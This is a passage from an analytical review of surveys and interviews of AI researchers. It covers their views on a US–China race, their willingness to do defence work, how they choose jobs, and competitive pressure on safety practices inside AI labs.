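The breakdown by where people took their first degree shows that place of training was associated with how soon they expected human-level AI, but it can't show whether the US–China rivalry influenced their views. "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea, and a first degree is weak evidence of where someone works now. A woman who studied at Tsinghua and has spent ten years at a San Francisco lab counts as Asian, and a Canadian who moved to Beijing counts as North American. If the rivalry influences either of them, it isn't clear which country it leads them to favour. Their forecasts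 also don't show whether they want any country to win.

Zeng and Sun suggest nearly the opposite, that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI somewhat later than scholars elsewhere. Their answers added up to about 90 percent of respondents only when "after 2120" was included, whereas an earlier international survey put its 90 percent point at 2109. This comparison is also shaky, because their figure seems to include everyone who gave any date, with the rest mostly saying never, and the most common answer was 2050. There may be a national difference in outlook, but these two results can't establish whether Chinese scholars expect strong AI sooner or later than others do.

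### From seeing a race to being moved by it

Even if a good survey found that 80 percent of researchers in both countries believed the United States and China were racing, that would not show that the race drives their work. For that to be true, they would also have to care which country wins, and caring would have to change something they do.

The 80 percent who say yes to the question about a race could include people who respond to it very differently. Nadia, the engineer who tells her parents that she worries about China, would say yes. So would Jun, an imaginary engineer at a lab in Hangzhou who reads about the race every week and thinks it foolish. He took the job because it pays well and lets him live near his mother, and he would do the same work at the same speed if every American lab closed tomorrow. A third researcher who would say yes might be so frightened by the race that she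 gives up a place at a frontier lab and tries to slow it down by studying how to verify a treaty.

Researchers' conduct also doesn't show, on its own, whether they see each other as rivals. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), a study of research links between countries, found that the United States and China have been drifting apart since the 2000s, both in how much their researchers collaborate and in how much knowledge they exchange. Rivalry between researchers could be a cause, but the drift began long before ChatGPT and has other possible explanations. Visas and funding rules can keep willing colleagues apart, and as China trained more AI researchers, each had more potential co-authors at home.

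A better test would vary what respondents assume about the rival and see whether their other answers change. A surveyor could tell a random half of the staff at American labs to suppose that inspectors had confirmed a six-month halt at every leading Chinese lab, tell the other half nothing, and then ask everyone how many weeks their own lab should spend testing its next model before release. If both halves averaged three weeks, fear of China would probably not be what was hurrying them, but it probably would be if those told about the halt averaged eight weeks and the rest three. The surveyor could run the same survey in China with the countries swapped, though respondents there might reasonably wonder whether it was safe to say that their own lab should slow down.

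## Surveys on military work and trust in governments

Two surveys asked AI researchers and engineers about military work in 2019 and 2020. The answers suggest that neither willingness nor refusal to build AI for the Pentagon is a very reliable sign of whether someone wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

### American AI professionals and the Pentagon

After thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for image-recognition software, much of the press described a rift between Silicon Valley and the military. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed people who work in AI to check whether the protesters were typical. They ran the survey for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Both halves of their paper's title, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War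 Machine?”*, come from respondents' answers.

They used LinkedIn to find people who listed skills such as machine learning or computer vision and who worked at AI companies in six US metropolitan areas, including San Francisco, Seattle and Washington, D.C. They emailed about 4,000 of these people between March and May 2020, and 160 (4 percent) responded. Most respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, and engineering was their most common activity. The sample therefore covers the wider AI industry rather than the frontier labs in particular.

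The response rate was so low that nonresponse bias could be large. The team tried an invitation that didn't mention defence or security, and about the same share of people replied, so the topic probably didn't deter many people. Those who replied may still have felt differently about the military from those who didn't, and Aiken and colleagues call their results only a first step.

The main question was how respondents felt about working on an AI project with Defense Department funding. Of the 140 who answered, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Few felt strongly either way. The answers may have been slightly more favorable because the questionnaire described the department in the department's own words, as providing the forces "needed to deter war and ensure our nation's security".

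Respondents on the West Coast were no more hostile than those on the East Coast, which counts against the idea of a rift with Silicon Valley in particular. Those who had done defence-funded work, or knew more about the department, were more positive. Doing the work may improve people's views of the military, or people who already like the military may be more likely to take it.

### Reasons for and against

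Respondents gave different reasons for doing such work depending on the question format. When asked to describe the most convincing reason in their own words, about 65 percent mentioned doing good, and the most common specific form was doing good for the country. One wrote of "helping protect my country and its citizens". About 40 percent mentioned research and funding. When respondents instead chose personally compelling benefits from a list, interesting problems ranked first and access to unique resources second. Just under half chose civic duty.

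Aiken and colleagues suggest that the list left out some kinds of doing good, or that it reminded people of attractions they hadn't thought of. The wording may also have mattered. In the open question, respondents read that people give different reasons for wanting this work, then named the most convincing one. An engineer who would take a contract for its drone data could honestly answer that national defence is the best argument for it. The list is probably the better guide to motives because its question was about what respondents found *personally* compelling. In Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020), a co-author also put cutting-edge research first and said patriotism was a reason for some.

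The main reason against taking the work was harm, which 59 percent mentioned in their own words. Some objected to killing of any kind, and one called much of the department's current work "basically pointless murder". Others objected only to offensive uses or to mass surveillance. The next most common group of reasons was practical, and included limits on publishing, paperwork and having little control over a project's direction. Few chose low prestige from the list of downsides, although it's hard to admit turning down work because it looks unimpressive.

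The survey's closest measure of a geopolitical motive was a question about what would make respondents more willing to take defence work. Of the 53 who already felt positive about such work, 40 percent said a greater threat to the United States from foreign adversaries would make them more willing. Of the 33 who felt negative, three people (9 percent) said the same. The threat would apparently make no difference to the rest of the positive group, though some of them may already have been as willing as they could be. The most common answer in both groups was the ability to provide a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief.

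### How much the project matters

Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of five descriptions, chosen at random, of a Defense Department contract that their employer might bid for. Two described using machine learning to help predict extreme weather for disaster relief, one in the United States and the other with allies around the world. Two described using it in augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle, one for the United States alone and the other with allies. The fifth described back-office administration.

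Eighty-six percent were willing to work on the US disaster project and 81 percent on the global one, but only 42 percent on the US battlefield project. The figure across all five descriptions was 64 percent, which implies that a little over half of those who read about the global battlefield project or the back-office work were willing. The groups were very small (the 42 percent is 8 people out of 19), but the gap between the disaster and battlefield projects is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Whether a project was for the United States alone or included allies made no detectable difference.

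The battlefield projects were also fairly mild. A headset helps a human soldier, and nothing in the description had software choosing whom to shoot.

Respondents then said what they would do if their employer bid for the contract. Overall, 36 percent would express interest in joining the project, 24 percent would do nothing and 20 percent would avoid working on it. Avoidance was the most common response to the battlefield projects, and some people would tell a superior about their concerns. Very few considered public protest or resignation. If these answers are accurate, an employer could bid for a battlefield contract and proceed without the staff who avoided it, provided it had enough other people with the right skills.

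### Conference authors on weapons and trust

Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a different population about military work. Their *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports the answers of 524 conference authors to the 2019 survey that *Skilled and Mobile* also used. According to Aiken and colleagues, 17 percent of those invited took part, and 80 percent of respondents worked in academia.

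These researchers overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human making the decision. They were less opposed to other military applications, particularly logistics algorithms. Zhang's team asked those who opposed an application what they would do if their organisation took it on. The most common answer was that they would avoid working on the project, and the second most common was that they would express concern. The CSET respondents described the same quiet resistance, but the percentages aren't comparable because the CSET survey asked everyone, including people who liked the project.

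Zhang and colleagues also asked how far respondents trusted various organisations to develop and manage AI in the public interest. Researchers trusted international organisations most, with the European Union at the top. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. A strong majority wanted research institutions to review work for possible harms before publishing it, which would slow down anyone hoping to publish first.

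Seventy-five people answered a very similar question about trust in the CSET survey. More than three quarters trusted academia and their own employer at least a fair amount. Fewer than half said the same of US technology companies, the US government or the US military, and most did not trust the Chinese government at all. In 2018, by contrast, the American public trusted university researchers most and the US military almost as much.

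Distrust of the Chinese government, like worry about authoritarian rulers in the AI Impacts survey, doesn't show that respondents wanted the United States to win. They also trusted international bodies and the European Union more than their own government and military, which is hard to reconcile with a simple wish for American victory. People can answer a question about trust without choosing between an American military they distrust somewhat and a Chinese government they distrust completely.

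Despite low trust in governments, nearly all the respondents CSET asked thought national governments should be responsible for limiting the harm from new AI technologies, and they ranked governments above companies. The respondents, who were mostly researchers and engineers themselves, ranked individual researchers and managers last, which suits their own interests.

### Why the two surveys differ

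Fewer than a quarter of CSET's respondents disliked the idea of defence work, while Zhang's respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on autonomous weapons. Most of this difference is probably due to the type of project. CSET's main question didn't mention weapons. In CSET's experiment, which randomly assigned the project each person read about, willingness to work on US projects was half as high for battlefield projects as for disaster relief. Opposition among Zhang's respondents was also lower for logistics than for autonomous weapons.

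A later survey comes close to separating the effect of the project asked about from the effect of who was asked. In 2021 the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, surveyed software engineers and other technical staff for *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. It received 1,178 responses from graduates of top computer science universities, employees of large Silicon Valley companies and employees of defence contractors, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*. Most respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. So American engineers similar to those in the CSET sample seem to share the views of the conference authors Zhang surveyed when asked about the same kind of weapon.

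Differences in wording can't easily explain the gap, and may even have narrowed it. Zhang asked what AI researchers in general should do, whereas CSET asked what respondents would do themselves. People are usually more willing to turn down a job than to object to others taking it, so all else equal, Zhang's question should have produced less opposition than CSET's, but it produced more. RAND asked about comfort, but as CSET points out, a person's comfort with a use of AI is only one of the things that determine whether they would work on it. An engineer might be comfortable with the Navy using AI to plan supply routes but not want to spend two years on the software.

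The difference in population must matter somewhat. Of the CSET respondents who gave their citizenship, 81 percent were US citizens, while most of Zhang's respondents lived outside the United States. For many of them the US military is foreign, and they could have had a very different force in mind when asked about national militaries. University researchers may also find it easier to refuse a project than company staff do. But the two surveys asked nearly the same question about trust, and the answers were similar. Both groups had little trust in the US government to develop AI and none in the Chinese government. If Zhang's respondents were far more anti-military, their answers on trust would probably have differed more.

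This evidence doesn't show precisely how much of the difference in results comes from the projects asked about, the wording of the questions, or the people surveyed. Measuring that would require a survey that asked both groups the same questions about the same projects. CSET's battlefield groups were too small for even a rough estimate.

### Refusing weapons work

Nadia, the engineer who worries about China, could turn down a job writing targeting software and still want American labs to stay ahead. She may doubt that the software can distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or distrust the people who would use it. She may also think the American lead depends on better general-purpose models and that a new targeting system would add little.

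The surveys suggest that there are many people like her. Civic duty was the only benefit on CSET's list that showed no statistically significant difference between respondents who felt positive about defence work and those who felt negative. Only 17 of the people who answered that question felt negative, so the survey could have missed a real difference, but some people do seem to feel a duty to their country and still not want defence work. CSET's respondents also mostly rated the US Navy favourably, although only a minority trusted the US military to develop AI in the public interest.

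About a third of the staff RAND surveyed at three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, a repost of RAND's key findings by Argentina's defence university, UNDEF. ExecutiveGov reports that more than 75 percent of each group in the survey saw Russia and China as serious threats, and that nearly 90 percent of participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. If the 90 percent figure is roughly right for the Silicon Valley staff too, about two thirds or more of those who were uncomfortable with lethal AI must have accepted the use of force to defend their country. Their objection would then be to a type of weapon or to who would control it, rather than to all use of force.

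Anthropic takes a similar position as a company. It argues that democracies must lead in AI, and it accepted a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), in early 2026 it refused to drop the contract's bans on the military using its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

### Accepting defence money

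Taking military money is also weak evidence of a geopolitical motive, because people have many other reasons to take it. Only half of the CSET respondents who felt positive about defence work chose advancing the department's mission as a compelling benefit. Some respondents were also attracted by the chance to influence the department, which could include making it more cautious.

Many people don't know that their employer does military work. Federal contracting data showed that 63 percent of the CSET respondents worked at a company that had held a Defense Department contract since 2015. About half said they had ever worked for an organisation with defence-funded work, but only roughly 23 percent said their current employer did such work. Some of the contracts may have ended, and not everyone answered the question, but the gap of about 40 percentage points is too large for these to be the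 most likely explanation. In a large company, an engineer who improves a search tool may not know that the Army uses it. Only 17 percent of respondents said they always knew who was funding their projects.

University researchers may know exactly where their funding comes from and have few alternatives. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) argue that AI researchers share responsibility for AI weapons, partly because the US military has funded the field since the 1960s. They cite an estimate that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, or 95 percent of all federal AI funding. Potential value isn't the same as money spent, and most of these contracts probably don't involve universities. Still, the larger the military's share of public AI funding, the less a researcher's decision to accept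 military money reveals about their motives.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia oppose military work and want colleagues to refuse it, so their account isn't neutral. But one of their arguments is relevant to interpreting the CSET results. They draw on an analysis of Defense Department grant calls from 2007 to 2023, which concluded that the label "basic research" gives scientists moral cover while still recruiting them to a military agenda. For example, some calls for basic research listed training students for the defence workforce as a criterion.

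In the CSET survey, a majority of respondents said they would be more willing to accept defence funding if it was only for basic research. Perhaps they wanted freedom to pursue interesting questions, or perhaps calling the work basic research let them avoid thinking about weapons. Either way, they weren't asking for the work most likely to help the United States beat a rival. A researcher who wanted to strengthen the military might well prefer an applied project that soldiers could use next year.

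### Whether the results still hold

All three surveys predate ChatGPT and the frontier labs' current defence contracts. RAND's is a partial and fairly weak retest of CSET's. It reached a similar population a year later and also found that most people accepted a good deal of military work, but its response rate was only 1.1 percent, and the U.S. Department of Defense paid for it, according to the department's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. If RAND's invitations mentioned the sponsor, people who dislike the department may have been especially likely to ignore them.

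There is no known survey from 2025 or 2026 that retests these results among technical staff, though one may exist. The recent polls cover other groups. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who are closer to being the labs' customers than their employees. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a poll of 1,976 US adults for a technology think tank, found that 53 percent thought companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Change Research asked 1,541 registered voters a similar question and found more support than opposition.

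These polls can't substitute for a survey of lab staff, because AI professionals and the public differed so much on trusting the military in the earlier surveys. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed in 2026, but it can't substitute for a survey either, because it leaves out the views of everyone who didn't sign.

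The 2020 results are probably out of date in at least one respect. Nearly 40 percent of CSET's respondents were neutral about defence work, and 59 percent were not at all familiar with any specific Defense Department AI project. After the public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, far fewer people at a frontier lab can be that uninformed, and some of those who were neutral must have made up their minds. The surveys don't show which way they went. The war in Ukraine may have persuaded some engineers that democracies need better weapons, while the argument over surveillance of Americans may have turned others against the Pentagon.

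The work has also changed. CSET described separate projects, such as a headset or a weather model, which an employee could join or avoid. A frontier lab trains one general-purpose model and may then sell it to hospitals, banks and the military. Engineers who improve the model's reasoning improve it for all of these customers, so they can hardly stay off the project, which was the most popular form of resistance in both surveys. A new survey would have to ask whether they would keep training the model if their employer sold it for a use they would refuse to work on themselves.

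## Surveys on why researchers choose their employers

If engineers at a frontier lab can't choose which uses of a model they work on, their main choice is whether to work there. Surveys on how AI researchers choose jobs mostly cover people other than these engineers, such as new PhDs, conference authors and students. The PhDs rated interesting work and good colleagues above pay, while the students put pay first. National purpose rarely comes up, but the surveys didn't list it as a possible answer.

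### What new PhDs wanted from a job

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020), a CSET study separate from the one on Pentagon work, surveyed people who had recently finished AI doctorates at top-ranked American universities. The team emailed 2,325 graduates between November 2019 and January 2020, and 254 (11 percent) completed the survey. Of these, 54 percent worked in academia and 38 percent in the private sector. An earlier CSET review of CVs from graduates of top programmes found 34 percent in academia and 60 percent in the private sector. The overall survey results therefore give extra weight to the preferences of people who didn't join companies.

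Respondents rated how much each of nine factors would make a job attractive. The four highest-rated were opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, the ability to pursue their research interests, and interesting technical challenges. Between 64 and 70 percent called each of these extremely important. About half said the same of location, salary and social impact. Family considerations and access to computing power and data came last.

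Respondents also picked up to five factors that had mattered most when they chose where to work after the doctorate. Location was more prominent in these answers, with 63 percent picking it, and social impact was less prominent. US citizens and international graduates gave salary about the same importance in an attractive job, but 61 percent of the international graduates working in the United States said it had been a main consideration in their actual decision, compared with 41 percent of the citizens. This doesn't necessarily mean that the international graduates cared more about money. Only 12 percent of them picked being near family and friends, compared with 43 percent of citizens, so more of them had room for salary among their five choices.

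Aiken and colleagues didn't break the motives down by the sector people had entered, so the survey can't show directly whether those who joined companies cared more about pay. The closest evidence comes from a third set of questions, in which each respondent rated a typical job in two randomly chosen sectors. About 100 people rated each sector. Respondents found academic jobs most attractive for colleagues, technical challenges and research interests, and unattractive only for pay. Compared with academia, large companies did best on pay and on access to computing power and data, though respondents also liked the technical challenges and opportunities for growth there.

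Academia was therefore strongest on three of the four things respondents said they cared about most, yet most graduates of these programmes went to companies. The scarcity of academic posts probably explains some of this. Some respondents may also care more about pay than they admit.

Only 31 percent of respondents were likely to consider a government job, but that is little evidence about their patriotism. Government jobs scored lowest on growth, colleagues and research interests, and fewer than one in five respondents had ever heard from a government recruiter. Someone who badly wants the United States to lead in AI could also reasonably think she would contribute more to that goal at Google than in a federal agency.

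### The taste for science

Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed over 400 PhD students in science and engineering. They defined a "taste for science" as a desire for independence, publishing and peer recognition, along with an interest in basic research. They measured concern about salary separately, so a student could score high or low on both. Students who preferred a career in industry had a weaker taste for science on average than those who preferred academia. They also cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in "downstream" work, which is closer to a finished product.

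This finding is about averages and doesn't mean that scientists in industry are there for the money. A student who wants people to use what she builds might prefer a company even if it paid the same as a university.

The taste for science also combines curiosity and the desire for recognition, which matter separately in a race. Independence and basic research appeal to curious people, such as Rotblat's colleagues who stayed at Los Alamos to see whether the calculations were right. Publishing and peer recognition are closer to the prestige motive. A curious researcher can be fairly content if another lab gets the result first, because she still learns the answer, while a researcher who wants the credit can't be.

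The finding is probably a weaker guide to AI now than it was to science in 2010. According to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), 70 percent of new PhDs in AI-related fields took private-sector jobs in 2023, up from 20 percent two decades earlier. Suppose 50 of every 100 graduates have a strong taste for science. When 20 went to companies, all of them could have come from the other 50. When 70 go, at least 20 must have a strong taste for science. Some of them may be giving up part of what they wanted, since Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues found in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026) that researchers who move to industry publish less.

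Career preferences also change during training. Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* describes a later study in which Roach and Sauermann followed 854 doctoral students. Eighty percent began with an interest in an academic career, and a third of those had lost it entirely by the time they neared graduation. So if a survey found that lab staff cared little about publishing, they might have felt that way before they applied or only afterwards.

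### Whether computing power draws people to companies

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than a university can normally afford. A researcher who wants to work on such models might join a large company for that reason alone, whatever she thinks of its products or pay.

CSET tested a version of this idea in a 2022 survey. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, report 410 complete responses from AI researchers in the United States, 274 in academia and 120 in industry. They found little sign that compute was most researchers' main constraint. Ninety percent said specialised knowledge or talent had been very or extremely important to their most significant project, and 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budgets doubled, about half would hire people first and about a fifth would buy compute first. In its 2023 report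 on the survey, CSET says most academics didn't cite compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry.

But these academics were the ones who had stayed in academia. Gelles and Kinoshita suggest in an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), that academics without much compute have already settled into subfields and projects that don't need it. One respondent wrote that they deliberately chose projects that a lack of resources wouldn't block. A researcher who badly wanted to train very large models had quite possibly moved to a company by 2022, and would then have answered as a member of industry.

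Gelles and colleagues also found that heavier users of compute were more likely to call it an important factor in leaving academia. So compute may matter a lot to the few people who join frontier labs, even though it matters little to the average AI researcher. The survey closed a few months before ChatGPT came out, when fewer academics had reason to think the most important experiments were out of their reach.

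The answers about talent may be more relevant to the choice of employer. A researcher who thinks good colleagues make a project succeed has a reason to work where they are, and companies can outbid universities for them.

### Moving between countries

*Skilled and Mobile*, a survey of 524 conference authors about moving abroad, let respondents choose any number of reasons from a list of six. Professional opportunities came first, at 91 percent, followed by lifestyle and culture (79 percent), the political climate of the destination (66 percent) and personal relations there (60 percent). Just under half picked the ease of immigration, and about a quarter picked immigration difficulties where they already lived. The list didn't include loyalty to a country, though a survey about moving abroad is where one would most expect to find it. Anyone motivated by it would have had to write it in under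 "other".

Political climate is the closest option, but it concerns what a country is like to live in. A researcher might avoid the United States because of how its politicians talk about immigrants, but have no view on whether it should beat China in AI.

Few respondents overall saw China as a likely destination, but 53 percent of those who took their first degree there reported more than a one-in-four chance of moving to China within three years. This looks a little like loyalty, but France and Switzerland also appealed most to people who had studied in the same country or nearby, and those drawn to Switzerland probably weren't trying to help it win an AI race. Family, language and old friends would explain all of these cases. The United States was a likely destination for at least 53 percent of the respondents from every country of first degree that the paper compares.

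People also don't necessarily want to move to the country they think will lead in science. *Skilled and Mobile* cites a 2012 survey of 2,314 readers of the journal Nature, mainly American and European academics. More than 60 percent expected China to be doing the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8 percent said they would move there.

Politics can change people's plans quickly, though. The AAU, an association of research universities, describes a survey of young scientists in all fields. The share likely to stay in the United States fell from 93 to 72 percent in six months, after the US administration disrupted research. The fall was larger among foreign researchers than among Americans. Loyalties don't usually change that fast, so most of these people were probably reacting to worse prospects. AI researchers may be less easily put off. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found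 that the United States was still keeping most of the top Chinese-origin AI researchers it already had, although more of their peers seemed to be staying in China in the first place.

### Students and the wider industry

Less specialised groups give pay more weight in surveys. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, recruited through university departments and Reddit. Pay had the best average rank among the listed considerations, and ethical concerns had the worst. Many respondents were worried about finding any job at all, so their situation was very different from that of a researcher with offers from two frontier labs.

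The team then showed students where the records of companies they had applied to conflicted with the students' stated concerns. Only 55 percent said they were now less likely to apply. Some argued that the company would just hire someone else. A lab's managers can reason the same way about their rivals, and in both cases the argument is only sometimes true. The students also seem to have underestimated how many of their peers shared their concerns. Thirty percent were concerned about their work serving military purposes, but the students guessed that only 17 percent of people in their field would be.

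A few students gave patriotic reasons when explaining how much particular issues, such as military use and invasions of privacy, concerned them. One wrote, "It would be an honor to serve my country through my work." But when students could add their own considerations for choosing a job, the additions that Abdalla and colleagues mention are a company's reputation, its usefulness for later career moves, and enjoyment of the work.

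G42's *What AI Experts Want From Their Employers* covers 750 people who worked with AI in the American technology industry or in company IT departments in late 2024. G42, an AI company, paid for the report, and a news outlet's content studio produced it as a guide for recruiters. Salary and bonuses were among the top three reasons to consider an offer for 38 percent of respondents, and cutting-edge technology was for 33 percent, although the report claims in its introduction that pay matters less than cutting-edge projects. Only 13 percent chose a match between their own values and the company's purpose. Yet half of junior staff rated that match "very important" when they didn't have to choose between it and other factors. The high ratings in CSET's survey of PhDs also seem less meaningful for this reason, because people can rate any number of things extremely important.

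### From job attributes to motives

None of these surveys was designed to measure the motives behind an AI race. Most of the job attributes they cover fit more than one of those motives, and some fit none.

| What people value in a job | Race motive it could express | What else it could express |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | Commercial | Debts, a family to support, a wish to feel valued |
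| Colleagues and professional culture | Prestige, or commercial through later earnings | Learning, pleasant company |
| Opportunities for growth | Commercial or prestige | Learning, more independence |
| Research interests and technical challenges | Prestige, if the aim is to be first | Curiosity |
| Compute and data | Prestige, if the aim is to join the leading team | Curiosity about questions that need large experiments |
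| Positive social impact | Geopolitical, if it means helping one's country lead | Curing diseases, making AI safer |
| Location and political climate | Geopolitical, if it means choosing a side | Family, personal freedom, a partner's job |

Pay is the motive that comes closest to matching an item on CSET's list for PhDs. The list had no item on an employer's reputation or on national purpose, so prestige and patriotism could be counted only under other items. Some patriotism may well have been counted as social impact, because when people in CSET's Pentagon survey mentioned doing good, they most often meant good for the country. That might partly explain why American PhDs picked social impact more often than international ones did, though the Americans may also have felt freer to turn down a higher salary.

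"Working with the best people" is particularly hard to interpret. A researcher who gives this reason may want to learn from her colleagues, in which case she could be happy at a lab that always finishes second, as long as they stayed. If she wants to be seen as one of the best, she needs the lab to keep winning. She may also be thinking of her next job, where the lab's prestige could bring her higher pay. One of the students in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* wrote that a famous company's name alone makes a résumé much stronger.

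Two hypothetical questions would help to separate these motives. Would Nadia have taken the job if she could never tell anyone where she worked? Would she have taken it if she had to stay until she retired, at a fixed salary? If she says yes to both, she probably wanted the learning or the company. If she would refuse the secret job but accept the permanent one, prestige is the likelier motive, because the permanent job has the famous name but can't lead to a job elsewhere. If she would refuse both, she may have been counting on a better-paid job later, although plenty of people would refuse a job for life because they like being able to leave.

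### Frontier lab staff

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a usable sample of frontier lab staff whether they joined for the mission, safety, pay or national purpose. The closest attempt to reach such staff was *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* by Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025). They collected 796 complete responses from people in AI, 354 of them in industry, and contacted leaders at companies including Google DeepMind to encourage their teams to take part. The survey covered belonging, misconduct and fairness at work, but not why respondents had taken their jobs.

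The survey of PhDs is probably the best substitute, since the labs hire many people like them, but its results on pay are out of date. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Someone who ranked technical challenges above salary in 2019 was probably not thinking of a difference that large.

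The word "mission" would also be ambiguous in a survey of lab staff. Someone who says they joined Anthropic "for the mission" could mean its responsible practices, its view that democracies must lead in AI, or its influence on other companies, which Amodei thinks is greater when Anthropic is ahead.

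## Interviews and small surveys on pressure inside AI companies

Researchers have rarely surveyed frontier lab staff about why they took their jobs. In a few small studies, they asked some staff about safety practices and automating AI research, and competition often came up. Other researchers have interviewed people who signed a call to pause AI development and people whose job is to raise objections before a product launches.

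### Who took part

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed specialists chosen for their expertise. Nearly half worked at a lab, a category that covered Microsoft and Meta as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is the largest group of lab staff in any of these studies, but an unusual one. Only 12 of the respondents who agreed to be named gave a lab as their affiliation, and 11 of those were at Google DeepMind. The selection also favoured people with a record in safety and governance, so the answers may be a poor guide to the views of engineers who train the models.

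Most recently, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They found seven through publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. They discussed AI systems that do AI research, and whether these could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each system designs a better successor until the process no longer needs people.

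Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked people why they had signed the "pause letter". This open letter, published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wrote their paper, *Why They're Worried*, for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, plus nearly every early signatory at MIT. Most of the people they quote are academics.

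The conversations in Vael Gates's *Interviews* took place in February and March 2022. Gates drew 92 of the 97 participants at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation offered payment and didn't mention AI safety. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5 percent replied, which skewed the sample towards sociable people with time to spare.

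For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people who work on "responsible AI", the effort to prevent harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy. They found participants through public events, LinkedIn and referrals. Many people they approached refused, often because of non-disclosure agreements.

| Study | People contacted | People who took part | Frontier lab staff | Main subject |
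|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 92 | 51 | 25, possibly including Microsoft and Meta | 50 practices that labs might adopt |
| Field and colleagues | 182 | 25 | 7 current, 4 former | Automating AI research |
| Struckman and Kupiec | 143 | 37, with 21 interviewed | None identified | Reasons for signing the pause letter |
| *Interviews* | Not reported | 97 | Not reported | Risks from advanced AI |
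| Ali and colleagues | Over 150 | 25 | Not reported | Obstacles to responsible AI work |

### Pausing, and telling other labs

Schuett's team asked respondents how far they agreed with statements about what labs should do. Ninety-two percent agreed that labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", and two people disagreed.

Lab staff agreed less strongly than the others. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.36, while academics and people from civil society both averaged 1.91. Each of those two groups had 11 members, so in each, ten strongly agreed and one somewhat agreed. The difference between lab staff and the rest was not statistically significant, but it is interesting because across all 50 statements lab staff agreed significantly more than either of the other groups.

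Schuett and colleagues didn't ask respondents for their reasons. Lab staff may have been thinking of what a pause would sacrifice, or of the difficulty of deciding when a capability is dangerous enough. Unlike the AI Impacts question about speed, the statement also doesn't specify whether rivals would slow down too. Nadia, whose team cut a safety test from three weeks to one, might agree to a pause by every lab but hesitate if only her lab had to pause.

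Statements about cooperation between labs got less support. Only 42 percent agreed that labs should notify one another before deploying powerful models, the lowest figure for any statement. Most of the other respondents were neutral or unsure. Fifty-nine percent agreed that labs should let researchers from other labs scrutinise their models before deployment. But 92 percent wanted labs to share information about security threats and incidents, and nobody was opposed.

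Lab staff were more favourable to scrutiny by other labs, at 1.22, than academics (0.33) or civil society (0.17). This doesn't support the idea that labs will cooperate against hackers but won't let competitors see their products, because staff guarding secrets from competitors should have been the least favourable group. Lab staff were less willing than the others to have labs notify a government before deployment, at 0.55, compared with 1.45 among academics and 1.00 in civil society. None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 39 people answered the question about scrutiny, so they are only hints.

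Competition came up more clearly when the team asked an open question. Twenty-one of the people invited to take the survey attended an online workshop, where the team asked what was blocking the creation of good safety practices. Some participants said labs might give up profit for safety only if other labs did the same. They also named "incentives to race", such as a lab thinking that a less responsible actor will get there first if it doesn't. Another obstacle was antitrust law, which can make companies wary of making agreements with competitors.

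Respondents could also propose practices the survey had missed. Two suggested a "merge and assist" clause, which commits a lab to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and help it instead. Another proposed that labs share the size of their computing clusters and their training plans so that none would misjudge how far ahead the others were.

### From a rival's launch to an engineer's deadline

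Competition between companies affects an engineer's daily work indirectly, through several other people. No single study traces the whole process, but together the studies cover most of it.

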